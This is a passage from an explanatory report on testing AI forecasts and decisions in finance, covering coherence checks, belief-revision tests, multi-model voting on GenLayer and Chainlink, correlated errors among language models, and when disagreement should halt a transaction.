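Paleka and colleagues compare different kinds of contradiction by treating the forecaster's probabilities as prices and calculating the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against them. The prices move as the trader bets, because at fixed prices the trader could repeat the same bets and earn an unlimited amount. Moving the price of an event from a to b earns the trader ln b − ln a if the event happens and ln(1 − b) − ln(1 − a) if it does not, where ln is the natural logarithm.

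Let p be the forecast for a default and q the forecast for no default. The trader chooses a coherent pair of prices, r for default and 1 − r for no default, and moves both markets there. The total profit is:

if the borrower defaults: 2 ln r − ln(p(1 − q))

if the borrower does not default: 2 ln(1 − r) − ln((1 − p)q)

A higher r raises the profit from a default and lowers the profit from no default, so the guaranteed profit is greatest when the two are equal. That happens when:

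r / (1 − r) = √(p(1 − q)) / √((1 − p)q)

Putting this r back into either line gives the guaranteed profit:

V = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

If the forecasts are coherent, q equals 1 − p, the two square roots add up to 1, and V is zero. For p = 0.5 and q = 0.6, the square roots are √0.2 = 0.447 and √0.3 = 0.548, which add up to 0.995, so V is about 0.010. The trader earns V by moving the prices to about 45% and 55%. Paleka and colleagues count any V of 0.01 or more as a failed check, so this pair narrowly fails.

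The same gap produces a higher V when forecasts are near 0% or 100%, as most default forecasts are. A 1% chance of default and an 89% chance of no default also add up to 90%, ten points short of 100%, but their V is 0.057, more than five times as high as in the previous example.

### Do contradictions reveal inaccurate forecasts?

Paleka and colleagues tested eight models available in 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini, on questions taken from forecasting websites or generated from news articles. Most models answered 5,000 groups of related questions. Contradictions were common. OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed the negation check on 58% of the groups from forecasting sites and 52% of those from news.

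The researchers then compared each forecaster's contradictions with its Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better, so a positive correlation in the table means that forecasters with worse contradictions tended to be less accurate. The last row uses errors on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, instead of contradictions.

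| Measure | Correlation with Brier score, forecasting sites | Correlation with Brier score, news |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional check | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| And check | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Negation check | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Expected-evidence check | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten checks | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Errors on MMLU | 0.55 | 0.38 |

The ten checks together predicted accuracy only slightly better than the exam did, so much of the correlation may reflect that better models do better at everything. The conditional check did well on both sets of questions and looks more useful. But these correlations compare one forecaster with another, whereas a bank usually has one agent and wants to know which of that agent's forecasts to distrust.

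*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested individual forecasts from seven recent models on problems with a known correct probability, such as whether a textile plant would close, given reports from newspapers with different track records. Each model estimated the probability directly. In separate requests, it also estimated how likely one newspaper was to be careful, and how likely the plant was to close if that newspaper was careful or careless. Potash combined these answers using the expected-evidence rule. In this example, the correct figures are 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

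Within every model, the direct estimate tended to have a larger error when it was further from the combined estimate. The average error was 2.2 to 4.8 times as large when the gap was wide as when it was narrow, although the two most coherent models had only two and four wide gaps. Part of this link is unavoidable, because two very different estimates of the same probability cannot both be close to the truth. For the same reason, the check is useful to a bank that does not know the truth.

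A bank cannot tell from the gap which estimate to keep. When the gap was wide, the combined estimate was closer to the truth in 64% of cases for Gemini 3.8 Flash but in only 28% for Claude Haiku 5.5. The bank would have to test each model on cases with known answers to learn which estimate is usually closer.

### Newer models

The best recent models rarely contradict themselves when the prompt contains all the evidence. In Potash's tests, the direct and combined estimates differed by an average of 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) also found that most models did very well on two checks of related outcomes within an event. One check tested whether a model rated an outcome at least as likely as another that implied it.

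Forecasts that require research can still be far from coherent. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1 a web search tool and asked it about real future events, each in a separate request. Its probabilities for an event and its opposite should have added up to 100%, but the sum was typically off by about 22 percentage points (root mean square). For sets of three or more outcomes that covered every possibility, the sum was typically off by about 47 points. GPT-5.1 is older than Potash's models, which may explain part of the difference. It also searched separately for each question, so it may have read different articles about the same event.

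Training a model to forecast can reduce some kinds of contradiction and increase others. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) ran the ten checks on a small Qwen3 model before and after such training. The average guaranteed profit fell by 15%. It fell on nine of the ten checks but rose by 46% on negation.

Models that output probabilities directly have similar problems. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) tested Jev, the service Khatchadourian used to gate banking requests. Its average negation gap was 6.4 points, compared with 12.2 and 29.3 for two ways of reading probabilities from Qwen3.8-27B. But when Jev judged three mutually exclusive labels in separate yes-or-no questions, their probabilities added to about 114%. It also gave different probabilities when it chose among the labels in a single question. A bank that blocks requests above a certain probability would therefore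 need a new threshold if it changed the form of the question.

### Does removing the contradictions make forecasts more accurate?

Paleka and colleagues tried to improve GPT-4o mini's forecasts by generating related questions and moving the answers to the coherent prices the trader would choose. This made the forecasts more consistent on the checks used for the correction, but did not reliably improve their accuracy or their consistency on other checks.

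In the default example, the smallest change that makes the forecasts of 8% by June and 6% by December consistent is to set both to 7%. If the true probabilities are 5% and 9%, this change improves both forecasts. If they are 4% and 6%, the December forecast was already right and the change makes it wrong. The bank cannot tell from the contradiction alone which case applies.

Yuan and colleagues trained a small model on past events to read a group of related forecasts and the reasoning behind each, then produce new forecasts. The table compares this method with simpler ones and with versions of it that each lack one part. All changes are relative to GPT-5.1's original forecasts, and negative figures are improvements.

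| Method | Brier score | Errors in sums | Errors in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| No reward for coherence in training | −9.7% | −52% | −37% |
| Repeated runs of one question instead of related questions | −8.9% | −58% | −50% |
| No access to the reasoning | −2.7% | −82% | −79% |
| Average of ten original forecasts | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Smallest change that removes all contradictions | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
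| GPT-5.1 with instructions to make the forecasts coherent | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

In the last row, GPT-5.1 removed every contradiction from its own forecasts but made them less accurate, which is a reason not to ask a model to tidy up its own forecasts. In Yuan and colleagues' method, removing the reasoning eliminated most of the gain in accuracy. Without either the related questions or the reward for coherence, the method was about as accurate, and neither difference was statistically significant. For accuracy, then, the table doesn't support their claim that the method succeeds because it reasons across related questions. A bank that finds a contradiction should therefore re-examine the evidence behind both forecasts rather than just adjust the numbers.

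A forecaster can also easily be perfectly coherent without knowing anything. Paleka and colleagues note that always answering 50% passes the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks. More realistically, an agent that reads the wrong company's accounts could give default probabilities that are coherent across dates but all far too low.

### Date order in market prices

Prediction markets show how coherent forecasts can be when contradictions cost money. On Polymarket, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens by a stated date, so a price of $0.20 implies a probability of about 20%. A contract with a later deadline should never be cheaper than one on the same event with an earlier deadline, because an event that happens by the earlier date has also happened by the later one. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) grouped geopolitical contracts that differed only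 in their deadline and compared their prices daily. The later contract was cheaper by more than two cents in only 0.6% of 12,573 comparisons.

Traders have a reason to correct inconsistent prices, because they can profit by buying the contract that is too cheap and selling the one that is too expensive. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, 2025) documents such opportunities on Polymarket, both within single markets and across related ones. No trader corrects a bank's internal forecasts, so the bank has to check them for contradictions itself.

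Prices can be consistent with each other and still give little warning. On 21 February 2026, a week before the US struck Iran, the contracts implied a 20% chance of a strike by 28 February, 63% by 31 March and 75% by the end of the year. These prices are coherent because the probability never falls as the deadline gets later, but someone concerned with the next week would have seen only a 20% risk. That figure was not necessarily a mistake, since events with a 20% probability should happen one time in five.

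Fan and colleagues also examined 208 unscheduled geopolitical events that happened. One day before the first report, prices pointed to the right outcome for only 56% of them, compared with all 51 scheduled central-bank decisions. Even an ideal forecaster would miss some surprises, so the 56% does not measure error, but it shows that passing the date-order check is a poor guide to how much warning a forecast will give.

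### Forecasts that change over time

Forecasts of the same event can change from one date to the next as news arrives. But nobody should be able to use what the forecaster already knows to predict that its next forecast will be higher or lower on average. If an agent puts a borrower's default risk at 50% today but can expect its forecast next week to average 60%, it should raise the forecast to 60% now.

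Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, derived a test from this principle. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a forecast. The uncertainty of a forecast x is x(1 − x), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. To see why, take a single change from x to y and subtract the reduction from the movement:

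(y − x)² − [x(1 − x) − y(1 − y)] = (2x − 1)(x − y)

The forecaster knows x today, and y must equal x on average, so the right-hand side is zero on average. Adding up the changes gives the same result for a whole path.

Suppose a rational forecast starts by giving a borrower a 50% chance of default. A quarterly report then moves the forecast to 80% or 20%, with equal chances. It ends at 100% if the borrower defaults or 0% if the borrower repays.

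| Path | Probability | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| 50% → 80% → 100% | 40% | 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.13 |
| 50% → 80% → 0% | 10% | 0.3² + 0.8² = 0.73 |
| 50% → 20% → 0% | 40% | 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.13 |
| 50% → 20% → 100% | 10% | 0.3² + 0.8² = 0.73 |

Uncertainty falls from 0.25 to zero on every path. The average movement is also 0.25 (0.8 × 0.13 + 0.2 × 0.73), as it should be, but no single path has that movement. One path in five has nearly three times as much, although the forecaster has made no mistake, so the test needs many paths. As *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) explains, a tester calculates movement minus uncertainty reduction for each path and checks whether the average differs significantly from zero. The paths can stop before the outcome, because the formula holds between any two dates.

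A single path can fail the test only by moving an extreme amount, so it can't fail for moving too little. In a 2019 version of their paper, Augenblick and Rabin show that a rational forecast starting at 50% has at most a 5% chance of a total movement above 2.07. An agent that kept swinging between 40% and 60% would need more than 50 swings to exceed that total.

Augenblick and Rabin recommend the averaging test only when the paths have a total movement of at least 3. If each forecast runs until the outcome is known, reaching that total takes about 12 borrowers who start at a 50% risk. Borrowers who start at a 2% risk have an expected movement of only 0.02 each, so the bank needs about 150 of them. It needs more if the same economic news moves all their forecasts together.

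The two economists applied the test to more than 3,000 people forecasting geopolitical events and found that their forecasts moved 20% more than the reduction in uncertainty justified. Predictions from an algorithm for baseball games moved slightly too little. On the betting exchange Betfair, price movement nearly equaled the reduction in uncertainty once the researchers had removed very rapid changes.

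### Language models' revisions

Language models also revise their forecasts in predictable ways. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tested on many questions whether a model's belief at the start of its reasoning predicted how that belief would change by the end. Another model rated the beliefs. The starting belief usually did predict the change, with high beliefs tending to rise further and low ones to fall. Where outcomes were known, this entrenchment was associated with lower accuracy.

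Run-to-run variation can produce the opposite pattern. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) warns that noisy measurements can make a rational agent appear to overreact. Suppose an agent receives no news and its average forecast stays at 50%, but each day's answer varies randomly with a standard deviation of five percentage points. After 100 daily changes, the expected movement is 0.5, with almost no reduction in uncertainty. Averaging five runs each day would cut the movement to 0.1. If a bank acts on single runs, however, the noise is a real fault because it changes the bank's decisions without any news.

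The movement test works for probabilities but not for forecasts of amounts, such as next quarter's inflation, unless the tester also knows how uncertain the amount is. Whether a two-point change is large depends on the quantity being forecast. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) used a different test, which can be run only after the outcomes are known. Qwen3-32B forecast the next values of artificial data series, and when it raised a forecast, the new forecast tended to be too high. This overreaction was strongest in series whose shocks faded quickly and weakest in those whose shocks were permanent.

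## Does agreement among several models show that a decision is right?

A model can make consistent forecasts that are all wrong, so many designers also compare its answer with those of other models. If three models dismiss the same money-laundering alert, a bank has more reason to trust the decision than if it had used only one. Their agreement adds less, however, the more often they make the same mistakes.

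### Voting on GenLayer

GenLayer is a blockchain whose smart contracts can query language models and read web pages. On most blockchains, every computer must get exactly the same result from a transaction. GenLayer's computers often would not, because two models can word the same answer differently and a web page can change between visits. Instead, a group of computers called validators, which run different AI models, vote on whether a proposed result is acceptable.

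A transaction goes through these steps:

1. One validator, the leader, runs the contract and proposes a result.
2. The other validators check the proposal, usually by doing the same task themselves, and submit encrypted votes, which they reveal later.
3. If a majority accepts the proposal, the contract uses the leader's result.
4. If a majority rejects it, the network chooses a new leader and tries again. If the validators still can't agree, the network marks the transaction "undetermined" and leaves the contract's data unchanged.
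5. After a result passes, anyone can appeal for a limited time. If nobody does, the result becomes permanent.

According to an older guide, GenLayer's *Optimistic Consensus Mechanism*, the first group has five validators, though developers can change the number.

The developer of each contract writes the rule for deciding whether a result is acceptable. GenLayer's *The Equivalence Principle* describes several kinds.

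| Rule | A validator accepts when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Its own output is identical | Data from another blockchain |
| Selected fields | The fields that contain the decision match | The winner and score of a game, but not the explanation |
| Numeric tolerance | Its own number is close enough | A price within 2% |
| Comparison by a language model | The model judges the two outputs equivalent under a written rule | Same outcome, different reasoning |
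| Comparison with the source | The leader's answer meets set criteria, given the source | A summary of an article |

A tolerance sometimes needs an exception. In one of GenLayer's examples, models score a piece of content from 0 to 10, and scores that differ by one point count as equivalent. But a score of 0 means rejection, so a 0 matches only another 0. Otherwise a 1 would match a 0, and the tolerance could turn a rejection into an acceptance.

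GenLayer also warns developers against checking only the format of an answer. If validators confirm only that the decision is one of three permitted labels and that the stated confidence is between 0 and 100, the leader still makes the decision alone, however many validators vote for it.

The contract stores the leader's value rather than an average, so a tolerance lets the leader shift the result slightly. Suppose a lending contract used GenLayer's 2% rule for prices. A borrower owes $1,700 against ten tokens, and the maximum loan-to-value ratio is 86%. The validators all find a price of $200, which makes the ratio 85%. If the leader proposes $196.50, the validators accept it because the difference is only 1.8%. The ratio is then 86.5%, so liquidators can sell the borrower's collateral.

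Anyone who thinks a result is wrong can appeal by putting up money, called a bond. GenLayer's *Appeals Process* explains that new validators then join the original group and first decide whether to reopen the case. If they do, a new leader produces a new result, and the combined group votes on it. Each further appeal doubles the number of validators until a majority forms or every validator has taken part. Appellants receive a reward if they succeed and may lose the bond if they fail. The process therefore depends on somebody noticing the mistake in time and risking money to appeal.

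### Chainlink's corporate-actions project

Chainlink, which runs blockchain oracles, has used several models to read announcements of corporate actions, such as dividends and stock splits. Companies usually publish these announcements as ordinary text, and banks have to turn them into data before they can pay investors or adjust their holdings.

The first phase, in 2024, included Swift, the messaging network for banks, and Euroclear, a European settlement company. Chainlink used GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Moroney (2024) explains in *The Trust Dilemma* that the system ran several combinations of model and prompt on each announcement. If they all gave the same result, the system could publish it on a blockchain; otherwise, a person could establish the facts.

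The second phase involved 24 institutions, including DTCC, which settles most US securities trades. Chainlink's *Establishing a Unified Standard for Asset Servicing* describes how the software sends each announcement to several models, which all fill in the same standard form. Its fields include the type of event, the security's identification number (ISIN) and the main dates. The software then compares the answers field by field, and an answer passes only if a large enough majority of the models give it. The operators can set the size of that majority.

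The agreed record first goes onto the blockchain as "unconfirmed". An authorised institution, such as the transfer agent that keeps the company's register of shareholders, then checks and signs it. Other institutions can add missing details. After confirmation, the system sends the record to other blockchains and through Swift's network.

Chainlink reports that the models reached consensus on 100% of the events it analysed, but does not report how many events there were. The trade publication PostTrade 360 puts agreement among the models at "nearly 100 per cent". Both figures measure agreement, not whether the answers were correct. A consensus rate of 100% does not mean that every model gave the same answer, since a large majority was enough for consensus.

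Chainlink also claims 100% data accuracy, but credits this to the institutions that checked and completed the records. A more useful figure would be the share of agreed fields that those institutions had to correct. Chainlink says the models reached an accurate consensus in all test cases when they filled in missing identifiers, but doesn't say how many cases there were. The project left more complex events, such as stock splits, for its next phase, so the results may not hold for announcements that need more interpretation.

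### Weighting news by agreement

A trading agent can also use agreement to decide which information to believe. In TrustTrade, a system described by Li, Gonsalves and colleagues (2026), in *TRUSTTRADE*, several agents built on different models write separate reports about a stock's finances, market data, news and public sentiment. The software splits these reports into individual claims and compares claims from different reports:

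similarity = λ × (closeness in meaning) + (1 − λ) × e^(−|x − x′|/σ)

Here x and x′ are the numbers in the two claims, σ sets how quickly a difference between them lowers the similarity, and λ balances words against numbers. The software groups similar claims and scores each group:

score = α × support + (1 − α) × cohesion

Support is the share of reports that contain the claim, cohesion is the average similarity within the group, and α sets their relative weight. Suppose two of three reports state that a company's revenue grew by about 10%, and their claims have a similarity of 0.9. With α at 0.5, the group scores 0.5 × 0.67 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.78. The trading agent relies mainly on claims with high scores.

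Li and colleagues tested the system on Apple, Google and Nvidia shares in the first quarter of 2024. Filtering the claims by agreement raised the average return from about 10% to about 26%, but the largest fall from a peak also grew, from about 3% to about 8%. The return was a little over three times the largest fall both with and without the filter. Larger positions alone could produce this pattern, so it is weak evidence that the filter selected better information.

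TrustTrade has two other parts. One calculates trends from past prices using fixed formulas, and adding it raised the return by about one percentage point and slightly reduced risk. The other records earlier trades and their results, and adding it lowered both risk and return.

The researchers compared the whole system with buying and holding, several rule-based strategies, single-model agents and 19 people from Harvard. Because the models might have remembered prices from 2024, they also ran a daily simulation from 1 January to 18 February 2026. They report that the system had higher returns and lower risk than the rule-based and single-model traders in that period, but the test was small, covering seven weeks and three large technology stocks.

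None of these results measures whether the claims that passed the filter were true. If all the agents find the same false news story, it gets full support. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the filter can also suppress a correct claim that only a minority of agents report. This is most likely when news is breaking, since one agent may find an announcement before the others.

### What three matching answers are worth

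GenLayer bases its design on Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem. If each voter is right more often than not, and their mistakes are independent, the majority of a larger group is more likely to be right. Language models often meet the first condition, but the second is much harder to meet.

Suppose three models each get 10% of cases wrong and can err in only one way, for example by dismissing an alert that they should escalate. If their errors are independent, the probability that all three are wrong is:

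0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

Now suppose that in half of all cases the models share one common draw, so a single random event with a 10% chance of error determines all three answers. This is a simple way to represent models that read the same misleading document or learned the same misconception. In the other half, their errors are still independent. The probability that all three are wrong is now:

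0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.001 = 0.0505, or about 5%

Each model is still wrong 10% of the time, so a bank that tested the models separately would not notice the difference.

The bank would also want to know how often a unanimous answer is wrong. With independent errors, all three models are right in 72.9% of cases and wrong in 0.1%, so about one unanimous answer in 730 is wrong. With the shared draws, all three are right in 81.5% of cases and wrong in 5.05%, so about one unanimous answer in 17 is wrong. That is still a lower error rate than a single model's, which is one in ten.

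In this example, the models with shared errors agree on 86.5% of cases, compared with 73% for the independent models. A high agreement rate like the one in Chainlink's project can therefore mean that the models are accurate or that they tend to make the same mistakes.

Adding models helps much less when they share errors. The next table shows how often the majority is wrong under the same assumptions.

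| Number of models | Independent errors | Shared draw in half of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 6.4% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.4% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 5.0% |

Adding more models cannot bring the last column below 5%. An appeal on GenLayer that raised the number of validators from five to eleven would remove nearly all the remaining independent errors, but hardly any of the shared ones.

These results also depend on the assumption that models can err in only one way. If there were two equally likely wrong answers, three models with independent errors would give the same wrong answer in only 0.025% of cases instead of 0.1%. Dates and amounts can be wrong in many ways, so independent errors in them rarely match. Shared draws would still produce the same wrong answer in 5% of cases, because models that share a draw would also share the wrong answer.

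### Independently written programs

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. Some hoped to make critical systems more reliable by having separate teams each write a version of a program and letting the versions vote. Others wanted to save on testing by assuming that an output was correct whenever two versions agreed on it.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written separately from the same specification fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 such programs without discussing their work with each other. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor, and had to pass 200 tests before it entered the experiment.

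The researchers then ran all the programs on one million random cases. Each program was very reliable on its own, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If the failures had been independent, this would have happened on only about 127 cases, according to the software-engineering blog Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Eight programs failed at once on two of the cases.

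About half of the faults affected more than one program, and students at different universities made the same mistakes. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student checked only for 0. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification had caused the shared faults, since they had already corrected it after an earlier experiment. They suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everybody.

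In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents that write software. They used 23 models in five agent systems, and each model wrote the program in three programming languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the initial tests. Two or more of those 48 failed together on 429 of the million cases, compared with an expected 115. They traced most of the errors to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

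Using different programming languages did little to prevent shared failures. Shape of Code counted the cases on which at least two programs in the same language failed and found 426 for Pascal, 424 for Python and 424 for Rust. There were 429 such cases overall, so at least 416 of them must have caused two or more programs to fail in all three languages.

Voting still helped, but much less than it would have if the programs had failed independently. A single program failed on an average of 387 cases, and a majority vote among three failed on 131. About two-thirds of the possible groups of three had no failures. With independent failures at the same average rate, a majority vote would have failed on fewer than one case per million.

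### Mistakes that language models share

The same pattern appears when language models answer questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. For a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

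Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A bank that picks the three most accurate models may therefore get less independence than it expects. These models can still be the right choice because they make fewer mistakes overall, but their remaining mistakes are more likely to match, so a vote is less likely to catch them.

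In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) estimated how many independent votes a panel of models is worth. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. The formula is:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of models and r is the average correlation between their errors. r is 0 if the models' errors are unrelated and 1 if the models always err together. Kohli measured 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise this above about 2.6. In the invented example, the three models have a correlation of 0.5 and are equivalent to 1.5 votes.

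All nine models were wrong on the same 51 of 1,000 items, and on 29 of those they all chose the same wrong label. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one item would have been expected to fool all nine. The panel's majority answer was right 72.0% of the time, almost the same as the best single model at 71.8%, and on two other sets of questions the best model beat the panel. Unanimous answers were more reliable, at 90.9% correct. But the task was ambiguous even for people, and the models were wrong on roughly a third of items, so these rates don't carry over directly to simpler financial decisions.

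A majority vote can also reject a correct answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, less than the best model's 90.5%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. If a lender used such a vote to check whether a contract was valid, the other models would often outvote the one that had found the right rule.

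Comparing models in pairs can underestimate how often a whole panel fails. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on maths problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2% (95% confidence interval 3.0% to 8.1%). A standard statistical model based on the correlations between pairs predicted only 2.3%. Voting cannot produce the right answer on such problems, because no model has proposed it. On an open question, the models may give different wrong answers, and a rule that requires agreement would then stop the decision.

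Shared errors also affect checks in which one model reviews another's answer, as GenLayer allows for summaries. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that a model adopts another system's wrong answer more readily when it resembles the model's own typical mistakes. For classifications and scores, GenLayer recommends that validators work out their own answer before comparing it with the leader's. This prevents the leader's answer from influencing theirs, but two models can still make the same mistake independently.

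### Models from different companies

Choosing models from different companies is the most common attempt to reduce shared errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested how well it works. The researchers, from the bank Capital One and Columbia University, had pairs of models judge whether statements were true. The probability that both models accept a false statement is:

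both wrong = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' error rates on false statements, and r is the correlation between their errors. The first term is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from that correlation.

In one version of the experiment, the researchers used a simple classifier to read each model's judgment from its internal calculations. The average correlation was 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. But the share of false statements that both models accepted barely differed, at 9.8% for same-family pairs and 8.9% for different-family pairs. With another type of classifier, the share was slightly higher for different-family pairs, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

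The formula shows that a lower correlation may not help much if the second model is less accurate. If both models are wrong 10% of the time, reducing the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the joint error rate from 4.2% to 3.3%. But if the second model is wrong 15% of the time, the joint error rate at a correlation of 0.26 is 4.3%. A bank should therefore choose a second model based on how often it and the first are measured to be wrong together, since a different brand name is only a weak sign of independence.

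In a small comparison on difficult science questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) also found that two of the three Claude models chose the same wrong answers as GPT models more often than chance would explain. The study was mainly about how often a model repeats its own answer.

### Different data and methods

A stronger defence is to add a check that is unlikely to fail for the same reason as the models, such as another source of data, a fixed rule or a person with access to separate records. In the borrowing example from the first section, comparing the feed with the exchanges' own volume figures would reveal the double-counted trades, which no model could detect from the faulty feed alone. The two sources must be independent, though, since two data vendors may buy their figures from the same supplier.

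In the example with three models, suppose separate data sources reduced the share of cases with a common draw from 50% to 10%. The probability that all three models are wrong would fall from 5.05% to 1.1%. Halving each model's error rate instead, with half of the cases still shared, would reduce it only to 2.5%.

Fixed rules can catch mistakes that every model makes. The last digit of an ISIN, for instance, is calculated from the other characters, so software can detect a misread character even if all the models misread it the same way. It can also reject a payment date that falls before the announcement. Neither check would catch the error if the models had all chosen another company's valid ISIN.

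Gorbett and colleagues tested a check that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. They gave each model a statement and its opposite in separate requests, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If two models each accept both statements, they must share an error. After the researchers corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, the check exposed between 30% and 78% of the false statements that both models had accepted in their written answers. It missed the rest because the models had consistently accepted the false statement and rejected the true one.

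There is also some evidence that diversity among models helps when they make different mistakes. Chen found that, among models of similar quality, groups with less correlated errors did better. On tasks with checkable answers, the gains came from adding models that failed on different questions rather than from simply adding more models. Voting also helped in the experiment by Ron and colleagues, where it removed about two-thirds of the failures even though the models' failures overlapped.

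The evidence for using separate data sources is less direct. None of these experiments changed only the models' data and measured how many shared errors disappeared. The argument for separate sources rests mainly on the borrowing example. It is convincing for faults in the data but not for gaps in the models' knowledge, because three models with separate, accurate feeds can still misapply the same accounting rule.

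People can provide a different method of checking, as they do in Chainlink's project. Human annotators had between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes by Kohli's measure, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the models on the same three sets of questions. But a person who sees only the record that the models agreed on may simply approve it. The check is stronger if the transfer agent compares the record with the original announcement and its own files.

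Knight and Leveson noted that hardware designers don't rely on chance to make backup systems different. They look for causes that could make several parts fail together and change the design to remove those causes. A bank can do something similar by running all its models on cases with known answers and examining the ones that every model got wrong. If most of these cases involve the same document format, a special parser for that format may help more than another model.

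## When should a disagreement stop a transaction?

A disagreement should stop a transaction only if decisions with disagreement are wrong more often than those without it, and if the delay costs less than the errors it prevents.

### Does disagreement predict error?

The most detailed test comes from question answering rather than finance. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) gave four models 200 questions that each required facts from two of ten short texts. The models could search for a text, open it or give an answer. Each model answered every question ten times at temperature 0.7, for 8,000 runs in all, and Mehta counted how many different sequences of actions the ten runs took.

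| Model | Correct when runs took one or two paths | Correct when runs took four or more |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 41.2% |
| GPT-5 | 85.9% | 53.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.4% | 60.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82.3% | 64.7% |

Hard questions explain part of the gap, since they lead to both more varied paths and more errors. After Mehta corrected for difficulty, the link remained significant for three models but disappeared for Claude. A bank rarely knows in advance which cases are hard, so disagreement can still be a useful warning.

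Mehta then accepted an answer only if three runs agreed on it. Accuracy rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, to 87–88%, for every model except Gemini, which gained about one point. The other three models answered only 54–62% of the questions. Taking the majority answer from three runs instead raised accuracy by at most two points. Disagreement was therefore more useful as a reason to stop than as a way to find the right answer. It also predicted errors better than the models' own confidence ratings, which were little better than guessing.

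The models took at most two paths and reached a wrong majority answer on 5.5–10% of questions. These cases made up 61% of Claude's errors but only 25% of Llama's, so checking for varied paths would miss a larger share of errors from Claude, the steadier model.

Disagreement can also come from an unclear task. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) found that ambiguous instructions reduced consistency more than the choice of model did. If a bank's agent keeps making conflicting decisions about the same type of alert, the bank may need to rewrite its policy for those alerts.

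### Disagreement on financial questions

Mehta's results may not carry over to finance. The models got 18–28% of the quiz questions wrong, and a bank would be unlikely to use an agent with that error rate. The questions also had short, fixed answers and the texts never changed, whereas a financial decision may have several defensible answers and depend on live data.

In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) ran a closer test with about 6,100 questions on large US companies' filings, such as what percentage a figure had changed by. Three small open models answered each question once, and Wang compared that first answer with eight more from the same model. Even when all eight agreed with it, the first answer was wrong 15–23% of the time. Disagreement flagged 37–88% of the wrong answers, but also 9–50% of the right ones. Llama-3.1-8B had the highest rate in both cases, and its answers were inconsistent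 on almost two-thirds of all questions.

Wang also trained a simple classifier to predict errors from a model's internal calculations. With enough reviewers to check a fifth of Qwen3-8B's answers, the classifier found 45% of all errors, compared with 37% when the model judged its own answers. For errors repeated in all eight samples, the figures were 40% and 23%. This method works only if the bank runs the model itself. The classifier also did much worse on a different set of financial questions, so a bank would have to train one for each task.

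### The break-even point

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions, of which 20 are wrong. A consistency check flags 60% of the wrong decisions and 5% of the right ones. It stops 12 wrong decisions and 49 right ones, 61 in all, and misses the other eight errors.

If every stop causes a delay and reviewers correct every error they see, the bank pays for 61 delays and avoids 12 errors. Stopping pays when:

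12 × (cost of an error) > 61 × (cost of a delay)

Stopping transactions therefore saves money only if an average error costs more than about five times as much as a delay. This break-even ratio is the number of stops divided by the number of errors caught. The next table applies Wang's detection rates to the same 1,000 decisions.

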